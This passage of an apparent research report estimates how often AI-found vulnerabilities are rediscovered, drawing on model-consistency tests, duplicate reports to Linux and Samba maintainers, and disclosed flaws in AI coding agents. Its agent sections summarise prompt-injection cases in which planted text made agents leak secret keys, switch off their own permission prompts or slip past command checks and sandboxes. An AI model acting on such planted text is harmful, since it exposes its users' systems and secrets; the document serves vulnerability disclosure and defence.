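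They also fit an earlier test by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, who gave models only the relevant snippets of code. According to The Decoder, all eight models caught the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep objected that AISLE's prompts had described how the vulnerability worked, which left the models little to discover.

A determined searcher can run an agent on every chunk of a file, as Vidoc did for less than $30 per file. VentureBeat put the cost of Anthropic's original OpenBSD campaign at about $20,000, although the run that found the flaw cost under $50. So the 11% success rate in David and Gervais's test applies to someone who makes a brief attempt on a whole file, and is too low for someone willing to search systematically. The contrast also means that a rumour naming the faulty function would remove most of the difficulty.

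### Running the same model again

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, tested whether two people using the same model on the same code would get the same answer. They had five configurations of Claude models audit ten small JavaScript programs five times each, then compared the results with 44 findings from a conventional scanner made by their employer, Snyk.

When a model found something on the scanner's list, it usually found it in every run. Counting each configuration separately, 134 of 158 such matches appeared in all five runs. The models' other reports were much less consistent. Of 161 unlisted findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

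One of the unlisted findings was probably a real database flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and all 25 model runs found it. But all 25 runs also reported a database flaw in another program, where the suspicious function only printed the query and never sent it to a database. So when two researchers get the same finding from the same model, their agreement doesn't prove that the flaw is real.

Models were less consistent on the real projects in AISLE's test. Only 38% of the flaws that a model found turned up in all four passes. Simecek and colleagues also report that a single pass finds, on average, 68% of what four passes find. These figures imply that if one pass found a flaw, another pass by the same model had a roughly 70% to 77% chance of finding it too. Real researchers would choose their own files and prompts, so their results should overlap less. Peter Gutmann wrote on the oss-security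 mailing list in April 2026 that Claude Opus produced at least some different findings each time he repeated a query.

Because of this variation, repeated passes find more flaws. Going from one pass to four added 12 to 20 flaws per model in AISLE's test. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, argued on the same list that an attacker's determination matters more than the strength of the model, because someone could run a small model several times and help it dig further. Simecek and colleagues' results partly support this. Small models found most of the flaws, but 10 of the 95 went undetected in all 80 passes.

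Using several models finds slightly more flaws than running the best one repeatedly. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 from four passes of GPT-5.6 luna, the strongest of the four.

### Three models searching the same projects

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test that is closer to how independent researchers work. The security company Echo had three models look for flaws in three established open-source projects, using the same search software and validation process for each. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

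The models produced 446 findings. After removing repeats, false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour, Echo had 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

The headline figure is therefore that the models agreed on 1 issue in 121, or less than 1%. But a researcher who has found a flaw with one model wants to know how likely another model is to find it, and that chance is much higher. To calculate it, count finds instead of issues:

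| Models that found the issue | Issues | Finds | Finds that another model also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Two | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Three | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 121 | 143 | 43 |

A find therefore had a 30% chance (43/143) of also appearing in the results of at least one of the other two models. The chance that a given other model also found it was lower, at 16% (46/286). Each of the 143 finds could be matched by two other models, which makes 286 possible matches. Of these, 40 came from issues that two models found and 6 from the one issue that all three found.

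These are averages over three models with different strengths, and one model's finds may be more likely to recur than another's. With only 21 shared issues, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the 30% estimate could be anywhere from about 20% to 39%. Some of the 121 may not be real flaws. Echo sent 55 findings rated High or Critical to automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. The other 24 could be genuine but less serious. Any remaining errors are probably mostly among the issues that only one model reported, and removing them would raise the overlap.

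The 16% is far below the 66% minimum for a given other model in AISLE's test. Differences in test design explain much of the gap. AISLE's models knew which files to read and had four passes, and the benchmark counted only the known flaws they reported. Echo's models had to choose where to look, and every surviving report counted. The 16% is therefore the more natural starting point for a flaw buried in a large project, while 66% suits one in a small piece of code that any searcher would examine. SRLabs, a security research company, found that four models caught different classes of vulnerability across two codebases, which supports Echo's finding of limited overlap.

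Cost would not have deterred many people from repeating Echo's search. The company spent about $303 on Mythos, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 on GLM-5.3. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, had passed on an objection from colleagues that public models were so slow and expensive that "someone else can find it with the same model" meant little more than "someone with enough time and money can find anything". Their objection may still be fair for the largest searches.

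### Duplicate reports in open-source projects

Maintainers' accounts add to the tests of what models can find again by showing what people actually report. Willison (2026) quotes Tarreau as saying that the Linux kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by the spring of 2026. Tarreau said that most of the recent reports were correct and that duplicates, which "never happened before", now arrived daily.

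Later accounts from the kernel agree. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote on oss-security that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, then proposed the kernel's rule that AI-found bugs count as public. In May, Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed people running the same tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. All these statements concern one project and mostly one mailing list, so together they count as one observation.

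Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, also reported duplicates from several independent groups using language models, within the embargo period. Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. He added that the invalid reports so far had each been invalid in a different way, which fits the unstable extra findings in Snyk's test.

Bagnall's figure of one third needs the same conversion as Echo's figures. Suppose that of every three valid bugs, two get one report each and the third gets two. Two of the four reports then concern a bug that someone else also reported. A person who reports a valid Samba bug would therefore have about a 50% chance that someone else reports it too, and a higher chance if some bugs get three or four reports.

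Bagnall's figure of a third of bugs, which was an impression rather than a count, is higher than the older duplicate rates for Android (21.9%) and Chrome (10.8%), but not hugely so. The change is clearer on the kernel list, where duplicates went from apparently unknown to daily.

At least one frequent reporter of AI-found bugs, the company ROI AI, disagreed, saying it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a quarter of reports were duplicates, as in the Samba example, twelve reports would include no duplicates only about 3% of the time. The project may not have finished checking them, but duplicate rates probably vary a lot between projects.

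Like the older bug records, all these accounts leave out hostile finders, who don't report what they find.

### OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger search in November 2026. In a single run, the company's cyber model validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. All were local privilege escalations, which let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

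Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reported that "a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed". This could mean that other people had independently found about 316 of the flaws, which would be the largest measurement of rediscovery so far. It could also mean that developers were publicly discussing OpenAI's own reports and patches, which would be expected under the kernel's rule for AI-found bugs and would not count as rediscovery. Because of this ambiguity, the one-third figure should not serve as a rediscovery rate.

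The total of 948 helps show whether the kernel's duplicates could be due to chance. Suppose the list receives 7.5 valid reports a day and each bug takes four days to fix, so about 30 reported bugs are open at any time. If researchers were drawing at random from 948 flaws, each new report would have a 30/948, or 3%, chance of matching an open one. The list would then receive a duplicate about every four days.

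Tarreau said duplicates came in daily, which would require a pool of only about 225 flaws. The inputs are rough, and the models available in the spring could probably find fewer flaws than OpenAI's model could in November. But the kernel also has many flaws that are not privilege escalations, which would make chance matches even rarer. Most likely, searchers keep finding the same easy flaws first, and the harder ones get far fewer duplicates.

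### Shares without a period

None of these figures comes with both a share and a period, so none can go straight into the hazard-rate formula.

| Evidence | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Simecek and colleagues, a given other model | At least 66% | None; four passes per model |
| David and Gervais, hits per attempt | 11% | None; one attempt |
| Echo's test, a given other model | 16% | None; one search per model |
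| Samba, valid bugs with more than one report | About a third | Not stated |
| Red Hat, duplicates | Not stated | Within the embargo, length not stated |
| Linux kernel, duplicates | Not stated | A few days |
| OpenAI's kernel flaws under public discussion | A third | Not stated |

The kernel developers' figures support the claim that some AI-found flaws have a second finder within days, but they don't show what fraction of flaws that is. The one-third figure in the Samba row can't fill that gap, because combining it with the kernel row would describe neither project. The combination would suggest, for example, that a third of bugs are found again within four days, which would mean a hazard of about 10% a day and near-certain rediscovery within 90 days.

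### Why reports arrive so close together

A kernel flaw can go unnoticed for years and then attract two reports on the same day, partly because developers often merge a fix within a few days. Hardly anybody reports the same bug after that, so almost any duplicate must arrive within days of the original. If second reports were spread evenly over a four-day window, about a quarter would come within the first 24 hours without any coordination.

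The simplest explanation for the duplicates is that people are using the same models in similar ways. The controlled tests support this. In AISLE's test, a second pass by the same model usually found the same flaw again. Different models also find some of the same flaws, though less often. A higher volume of reports adds to the duplicates because each new report has more open reports to match. But similar tools do not fully explain the timing of the duplicates, because two people could use the same model months apart.

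New model releases could explain that part. A stronger model makes a batch of old flaws findable, and many people use it to search the same well-known projects in the same week. If so, the hazard for a given flaw should jump after a release and then fall as people find and fix the easy cases. This is plausible, but none of the maintainers' accounts compares the dates of duplicate reports with the dates of model releases.

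According to *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), Kroah-Hartman presented a more worrying theory in an August 2026 talk. He thinks that once one user finds a bug with a public AI service, the service shares the result with other users who ask similar questions. If he is right, anything a person tells a hosted chatbot should count as public. A commenter under Samuel's post offered a simpler explanation, that everyone uses the same four or five models and asks for the same things.

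There are reasons to doubt the leak theory. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new information takes about six months to reach a public model through training, which is far too slow to explain duplicates within days. Some providers also promise in business contracts that one customer's data will not reach another. But Stanley was not sure that providers keep these promises, and a provider could in principle pass on results faster than training would. Stanley also noted that developers were already using public AI services to work on reports still under embargo, so plenty of confidential material could leak.

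But no source here documents such a leak, and the duplicates can be explained without one. Echo's three models came from three different companies, and their findings still had 21 issues in common. Shared models, higher volume and a limited supply of easy flaws can explain most of what maintainers describe. Release dates probably contribute too, though this is untested.

What a finder should do depends on which theory is right. If providers leak, a researcher could slow rediscovery by running a model on a private machine. If the cause is that everyone has similar tools, a private machine makes no difference, because the next person will find the flaw independently. Maintainers could learn more about the cause by asking each reporter which model they used. A leak at one provider cannot easily explain matching reports from people who used different providers or ran open-weight models on their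 own computers.

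## Which flaws AI agents have and how often several people find the same one

The rediscovery rates so far come from browsers, phones, operating systems and other conventional software. There seems to be no published rate for AI agents. The well-documented cases for agents mostly involve coding agents in 2025 and 2026. In a few, two or more parties found the same flaw within weeks of each other. In many more, researchers found similar flaws in different products, which is easy to mistake for rediscovery but has different consequences for an embargo.

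### Three kinds of agent flaw

Agent flaws are easiest to sort by what has to change to fix them. A harness bug is an ordinary programming mistake in one product, which its developer can patch. A shared design flaw is a bad decision that several developers made independently, such as an approval dialog that shows the wrong file name, and each of them has to correct it. A model weakness is a tendency of the language model, such as obeying instructions planted in text it reads. Training and safeguards can reduce it, but no single patch removes it.

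| | Harness bug | Shared design flaw | Model weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can search | Anyone with the program, more easily with its source code | Anyone who can install several products | Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it |
| Main cost | Reading or testing one product's code | One good idea, then a short test per product | Repeated tries, because results vary |
| Does one find point to others? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, especially in products that use the same model |
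| Who can deploy a fix | The maker, then users who update | Each maker separately | The model's developer in part; harness makers and users can limit the damage |

Many attacks combine these flaws. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes a flaw in the sandbox of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The sandbox let commands write to whatever folder the model chose to work in. An outsider normally can't choose that folder, but planted text could make the model choose a dangerous one. Cursor fixed the problem in its editor, so the flaw counts as a harness bug, even though the attack began with prompt injection.

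### Ordinary bugs in the harness

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a simple harness bug. On Windows, Cursor looked for the version-control program Git in several places, including the project folder. If somebody opened a stranger's project that contained a malicious git.exe, Cursor would run it immediately.

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found the flaw on December 15, 2025 and reported it the same day. It got no answer for a month because an automated invitation to Cursor's private bounty programme had failed to go out. It resubmitted the report on January 15, 2026 through HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. The programme closed the report the next day as out of scope, then reopened it after someone reproduced the bug. HackerOne confirmed on January 20 that Cursor had the details. Mindgard kept asking for updates, got no substantive reply, and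 published the full details on July 14, 211 days after its first report. The flaw received a CVE three days later, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).

This flaw should have been easy to rediscover. GCVE's *Remote Code Execution in Git Credential Manager Core* records the same mistake in another Windows program in 2020, so anyone who remembered that case could have checked Cursor for it. Mindgard mentions no second finder. But an honest one would have reported the flaw to the same private programme, which had stopped answering Mindgard's questions, and a hostile one would have told nobody. So although this simple flaw stayed out of the news for seven months, other people may have found it.

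Open-source agents are easier to search for flaws, because anyone can read the code or cheaply have a model read it, as Vidoc Security did with conventional software. The most closely examined agent is probably OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer and answer messages. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories filed against the agent between January 31 and April 15, 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging patches for the first batch.

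Nearly all of these advisories concern the harness. The largest group, 121 advisories, involves the gateway that passes messages between OpenClaw's components, and only 11 involve the text that the model reads. This partly reflects what the maintainers accept as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's founder complains about reports whose only argument is that the agent runs commands.

A single bad assumption can produce dozens of harness bugs. The component that decides which commands may run accounts for 77 advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this concentration to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do by examining its text. Attackers can write the same command in many ways, so they kept finding new forms that got past the check, and a patch for one form does not necessarily stop another.

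Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, in *Bad Vibes*, a Black Hat talk, found the same weakness well beyond OpenClaw. They reported 26 command-injection flaws in 16 products, in which an agent approved a harmless-looking command that contained a forbidden one. Seven of the 26 received CVEs, and five of those seven were not yet public. They also reported 43 flaws in how agents protect files, with nine CVEs, and 13 ways out of sandboxes, with one. (The product-by-product figures for file flaws add up to 42, so the 43 may be a slip.)

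Only about a fifth of these flaws received a CVE. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say most of the big vendors fixed the bugs quickly but were slow to assign identifiers. A study that measured rediscovery from CVE records would therefore miss most flaws like these.

### Design flaws that several vendors share

*GhostApproval* began on February 10, 2026, when researchers at the security company Wiz asked what a coding agent would do with a symbolic link. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that redirects whoever opens it to another file, and attackers have misused symlinks for decades. All six agents that Wiz tested followed links out of the project folder. Several showed the user only the link's harmless-looking name when asking for approval, and others wrote to the linked file before asking.

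Wiz had reported the problem to all six vendors by March 5, just 23 days after the initial idea. Their responses differed widely:

| Product | First report | Outcome by publication on July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augment | February 12 | Acknowledged on February 24, no fix announced |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 14 | Rejected as outside the threat model, though later versions warn the user |
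| Antigravity (Google) | February 26 | Fixed on May 22 |
| Cursor | February 27 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | March 2 | Acknowledged on June 23, no fix announced |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | March 5 | Fixed on May 27 |

Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that approval means little if the dialog names the wrong file. On July 7 Anthropic added that, after an internal review, it had shipped a symlink warning on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report. If so, Anthropic's staff found the problem first and Wiz rediscovered it. But the warning shipped in version 2.1.32, and Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the companies seem to disagree about whether the warning worked.

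On May 26, while Wiz's findings were still secret, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) described a closely related attack. Both attacks relied on a misleading approval, but in this one the agent copied a file with a system command instead of using its own editing tool. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI.

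Anthropic rejected this report too, but soon changed Claude Code to show where the copied file would end up. Google and OpenAI declined because the user approves the command. Google's refusal is odd, since it had fixed Wiz's symlink flaw in Antigravity a few days earlier. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symlinks, and xAI and GitHub had not replied by publication.

Adversa AI blames the flaw on four design choices that all these products share. The products trust instruction files supplied with a project, let the agent run system commands, show the text of a command instead of its effect, and start tools listed in a settings file. Any agent built this way would probably be vulnerable, including unreleased ones. Someone who finds such a flaw in one product therefore knows what to try in the others.

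Elad Meged of Novee Security found another shared flaw in automated versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that one part of each product marked something as safe, and another part relied on that mark for a more dangerous purpose. Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at Black Hat in August. He tested the vendors' own code repositories with default settings, so the flaw did not depend on careless configuration by users.

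The vendors needed different fixes for what Meged calls the same flaw. Google rated its case 10 out of 10 for severity and redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. OpenAI separated two steps that had shared a workspace. Anthropic patched three vulnerabilities, as Meged found a new one after each patch.

Ari Marzuk's IDEsaster research, published in December 2025, covered even more products. Marzuk reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, many of which combined prompt injection with ordinary features of the underlying editors. Twenty-four of the flaws had CVEs by then, a much higher share than in Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's survey.

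### Weaknesses in how the model treats text

People can look for prompt injection flaws without access to source code and with little technical skill. Aonan Guan and collaborators at Johns Hopkins University published Comment and Control in April 2026. It describes how text in comments and proposed code changes made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. The vendors paid bounties but issued no public advisories.

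The maker of an agent often cannot fix the model it uses. OpenClaw, for instance, can use Claude, GPT or a model on the user's computer, and its maintainers do not control the commercial models. Even a model's developer can only make attacks less likely to succeed. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant of the models tested in 2025, but could still reliably trick it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* therefore recommends editor features that may reduce the risk.

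Limits in the harness don't stop every attack. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious OpenClaw add-on that delivered malware through instructions to the model. This route bypassed the component that checks commands, so better command checks would not have stopped the attack.

Prompt injection also differs from ordinary bugs in that the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that an attack using invisible text worked several times but was often very unreliable, and that models commonly refuse such text. But according to *CVE-2025-62453*, a short secondary summary, the editor VS Code turned off most of the randomness in its agent's model, so an attack that worked once would usually work again.

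Suppose an attack text succeeds on a share s of tries. The chance of seeing it succeed at least once in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

if the tries are independent. With s = 10%, a vendor who tries the attack three times will miss it 73% of the time, and needs 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing it work. Two people can therefore hold the same working attack while one of them believes it has failed.

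### What counts as the same flaw

For disclosure decisions, two findings are best treated as the same flaw if fixing one would also stop the other, because until that fix arrives, the second finder can attack the same users. HoF-Bench's stricter matching rule suits grading a model's answers, but it could count two attacks as separate flaws when they use the same hole in different ways.

For harness bugs, it works well to count two attacks that go through the same faulty code as the same flaw if one patch closes both. By this rule, two ways past OpenClaw's command check are different flaws if each needs its own patch, even though they exploit the same bad assumption.

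A design error that appears in two products counts as two flaws, because a patch for Cursor does not protect people who use Windsurf. When several researchers find such an error in different products, they have converged on a class of flaw rather than rediscovered a single flaw. This convergence is evidence that others may soon find each product's version.

With prompt injection, the wording of the planted text doesn't matter much if a change to the harness can stop the attack. Two people who discover that a web page can make an agent send email have found the same flaw, however differently they phrased their instructions, because requiring approval before the agent sends email would stop both attacks. If the only defence is to train the model against particular wordings or filter them out, the text has to match for the two findings to count as the same flaw. The comparison should use the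 same model and harness version, with enough tries to measure a success rate, since one failure proves very little.

The symlink cases show how much the choice of rule matters. Three teams were working on them before any had published. Ravia's team at Cato AI Labs reported a symlink flaw to Cursor on February 19, 2026, eight days before Wiz did, and Adversa AI's attacks came by late May. The table shows how many of Wiz's six findings Cato or Adversa also made.

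| Rule for "the same flaw" | Findings that match | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, step by step | None | 0% |
| One fix stops both | Cursor, probably | 17% |
| Same design error in the same product | Cursor and Claude Code | 33% |
| As above, but Antigravity and its command-line version count as one product | Cursor, Claude Code and Antigravity | 50% |
| Same design error in any product | All six | 100% |

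These percentages are not estimates for agents in general, because they come from only six findings in a well-publicised case. The other two teams also do not report testing Amazon Q, Augment or Windsurf, so the findings in those tools may be unmatched because nobody else looked.

Cursor is only a probable match under the one-fix rule. Ravia and Wiz both cite CVE-2026-50549 and say version 3.0 fixed the problem, but they describe it differently. Wiz says the user approves an edit after seeing only the link's name. Ravia says Cursor tries to check where the link leads, the check fails, and Cursor writes to the file without asking. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record, matches Ravia's description and does not name a finder. Version 3.0 may have stopped both attacks with one change or with two separate changes.

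(The dates are also inconsistent. Ravia says that version 3.0 came out on April 2 and that Cursor confirmed on June 1 that it had contained the symlink fix. Wiz's timeline puts the release of the fix on June 5.)

Adversa AI's attack is a different flaw under this rule, although Cursor called it a duplicate. The attack worked on version 2026.05.20 of Cursor's command-line agent. Judging by its number, that version came out weeks after version 3.0 of the editor. Either the command-line agent had not received the fix or the fix did not cover copied files, so people using the agent were still exposed. Cursor told Adversa AI that the attack was another way to exploit the same underlying flaw, which may well be true of the design.

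The two Claude Code findings are separate for the same reason. Anthropic says it added a warning to the editing dialog in February, but Adversa AI still got a copied file past the user in version 2.1.128.

One, two or three teams found the Cursor symlink flaw, depending on the rule for what counts as the same flaw. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman may be a fourth. They say that most agents make the mistake Ravia describes, falling back on the unchecked path when the check fails. They also reported two sandbox escapes to Cursor, but their slides do not make clear whether the symlink flaw was one of them.

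### Cases where several people found one flaw

The best-documented case of rediscovery in an agent is CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Planted text could make Copilot change its own settings so that it stopped asking for permission before running commands. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported it to Microsoft on June 29, 2025. A few weeks later Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August.

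Persistent Security's *Part III* says the company reported the same CVE in June 2025, so the two reports were less than a month apart. Rehberger says Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also found the flaw and that Ari Marzuk seems to have discovered it in parallel. GitHub's own security team may have found it even earlier. *CVE-2025-62453* says the pattern was demonstrated internally around May 28, but it describes the outside reports as variants, so one fix might not have stopped them all.

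Not counting GitHub's team, two outside parties reported the flaw within a month and a third probably knew of it. This is strong evidence that this flaw was easy to find, but not that agent flaws in general are, because people write about parallel discovery when it happens and seldom mention when only one party found a flaw.

The Cursor symlink flaw is the next best case, with eight days between the reports. Who found it first is less certain than who reported it first, because Wiz had the idea on February 10 but does not say when it first tried Cursor, and Ravia does not give a discovery date.

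A third likely case is CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker take over the agent if the user opened a malicious link. The GCVE (2026) record cites separate write-ups by two security companies, depthfirst and Ethiack. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) says that depthfirst's automated system found one weakness in the code and a researcher combined it with another. The two companies probably found the flaw independently, but the record doesn't show when each reported it.

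Databases also use "duplicate" for a second record of the same discovery, so counting duplicates automatically could overstate rediscovery. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) is labelled "Duplicate Advisory" for this same OpenClaw flaw. It cites depthfirst's write-up and has been withdrawn in favour of an earlier entry, so it looks like a second record of one discovery.

Another Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, let an agent run hidden scripts while using Git. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013* (2026) lists Daniel Teixeira under the flaw's name, while Doolpa (2026) treats a write-up by Novee Security as the primary disclosure. Teixeira and Novee may have found the flaw independently or together, or one may have analysed the other's discovery. The flaw should be left out of any count until an advisory makes clear who found what.

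### What a measured rate would need

These cases include some duplicates but no total to divide them by. To calculate a rediscovery rate, we would need a complete list of the flaws reported to a vendor, with the date of every report and a note of which reports described the same flaw. Bounty programmes hold such lists, but none seems to have published a duplicate count for agents.

OpenClaw's figures come closest to measuring how often several people find the same flaw. Its founder says it received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, leaving 28 in some other state. skills.sh's *Security Triage*, a set of instructions for reviewing OpenClaw reports, allows reviewers to close a report that duplicates an existing advisory or an issue that is already fixed, so some of the 746 may be duplicate reports of real flaws.

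If a tenth of the closed reports were duplicates of published flaws, that would be 75 reports against 535 flaws, a rediscovery rate of up to 14%. If half were, the rate could be as high as 70%. The founder's examples of bad reports mostly describe normal behaviour as a vulnerability, which suggests that few were duplicates. The maintainers could show how many were by publishing the reason and date for each closure.

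Researchers could apply the one-fix rule to much of this material. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports a search for the code change that fixed the flaw in each of the 602 OpenClaw advisories published by May 15, 2026. The search found the fix for 472 of them (78%). Two advisories with the same fix might describe the same flaw. But this check would only catch duplicates that the maintainers had published by mistake, because the ones they recognised would be among the closed reports.

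The way vendors handle reports makes duplicates harder to count elsewhere. Cursor rejected Ravia's reports on February 23 because its threat model did not cover attacks through outside tools. Ravia's team appealed on February 26, and Cursor reopened the reports one day before Wiz's arrived. Without the appeal, Cursor might have had no open report to match with Wiz's, and so might not have recorded a duplicate.

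A vendor may also say that it already knows about a flaw without saying how it learned of it. GitHub confirmed a flaw that PromptArmor had reported in Copilot's command-line agent but called it "a known issue", according to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*. An employee or another outsider may have found the flaw first, which would make PromptArmor's finding a rediscovery, or GitHub may have accepted the risk when it designed the product. Only an earlier outside report would show that the flaw was already known beyond the company.

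Cases of several people finding the same class of flaw are much better documented than cases of several people finding the same individual flaw, but they should somewhat raise the estimated rediscovery rate for individual flaws. Adversa AI published its symlink attack, with demonstrations for several agents, on May 26, six weeks before Wiz's embargo ended. Anyone who read the post could have tried the idea on Augment or Windsurf, neither of which had announced a fix. No one has measured how many people do this. Someone who finds a design flaw shared by several products has to consider everyone testing any of those products, whereas for a mistake in one program, such as Cursor's git.exe bug, the people testing that program matter most.

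## Estimating how soon someone else will find a given flaw

Without a published rediscovery rate for AI agents, a person who finds a flaw in one has to build an estimate from what researchers measured on other software. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Decide whether the flaw is a bug in one product's harness, a design mistake that several products share, or a weakness in the model.
2. Pick a measured rediscovery rate for the most similar flaws, along with the period it covers.
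3. Adjust the rate for how many people are searching, how capable their tools are, and how much those tools overlap.
4. Estimate the hostile share, which is the fraction of likely finders who would use or sell the flaw.
5. Compute the chance of hostile rediscovery over the period in question, such as a 90-day embargo.
6. Revise the estimate when a duplicate report arrives, when a long time passes without one, or when a stronger model comes out.

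The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Most of the error comes from steps 2 to 4, which involve a lot of guessing.

### Picking a rate and its period

A certain line of documentation might cause a coding agent to run a command unasked. If the same line also works on two other agents, the estimated chance of rediscovery should start higher than for a flaw in one product.

For bugs that are easy to find, the older records show that 9.5% in Chrome and 20.2% in Android were rediscovered within three months. For flaws that took an expert weeks to find, they include RAND's estimate that 14% to 21% are rediscovered within the first year. Figures from the AI period, such as Bagnall's one third for Samba, can't be converted to rates without assuming a length of time.

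A test on Windows allows a rough estimate of how many flaws other people find in a given period. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve parts of a December 2025 build of the Windows kernel. They then tried the crashes on a build released nine months later, and 110 of the models' 248 findings still worked. If other people had found all of the remaining 138, that would be 56% in nine months, or about 23% in 90 days at a constant rate. The true share is probably lower, because Microsoft may have removed some flaws while rewriting code for other reasons, and some of the crashes are intermittent. Still, the result makes a 90-day rate of 10% or 20% plausible for flaws that AI models can find in heavily searched software.

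Older rediscovery rates are likely too low for today. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Rates from controlled tests tend to be too high, because finding a known flaw is much easier when the search starts in the right subsystem than when it is unguided, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues.

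The number of flaws a model finds can also change by a third between two runs, according to *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). A rate based on one search per model, like the 16% from Echo's test, is therefore less certain than its sample size suggests.

### Adding up many weak searchers

Suppose each of n searchers has a chance p of finding the flaw, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

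P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Echo's test, when one model found a flaw, any given other model had a 16% chance of finding it too. If searchers work independently and each has a 16% chance, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 58% with five searchers, 83% with ten and 97% with twenty. So a flaw that any one searcher would probably miss can still be very likely to be found when many are searching.

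If the researcher expects ten serious searches of the product over the next 90 days, then 83% is the probability that someone else will find the flaw within that period, equivalent to a hazard of about 0.019 a day.

But 83% is too high, because searchers tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. The ten models that Simecek and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 54%. If they had succeeded independently at that rate, we would expect less than one flaw that all ten found and less than one that all ten missed. The actual counts were 21 and 11. In the test by David and Gervais, the overall success rate was 11%. Nine independent attempts per flaw at that rate should have found about four of the six flaws, but the actual attempts found two.

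Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how far this agreement extends across models. They had AI agents audit 20 open-source projects and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. They then grouped the bugs by how many of nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found them. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that no Luna run had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found. (These were ordinary bugs, only some of them relevant to security.)

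We can use those two numbers to correct the calculation. Suppose every flaw is either easy, with an 87% chance of being found per search, or hard, with a 5% chance. For the average to be 16%, about 13% of flaws must be easy. Ten searchers would then find nearly all of the easy flaws but only 40% of the hard ones, or 48% of all flaws instead of 83%. The 48% is an illustration, because real flaws don't fall into two neat groups. If all searchers found exactly the same flaws, ten of them would find 16%, the same as one.

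### Whose searches count, and for how much

The size of the correction depends on how similar the searchers' tools are. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same AI-based tool. That version contained 21 flaws that people later disclosed. Sixteen of them never reached the language model, mostly because the tool's rules for choosing suspicious code did not cover them, so no number of reruns would have found them. The ten runs found four of the other five.

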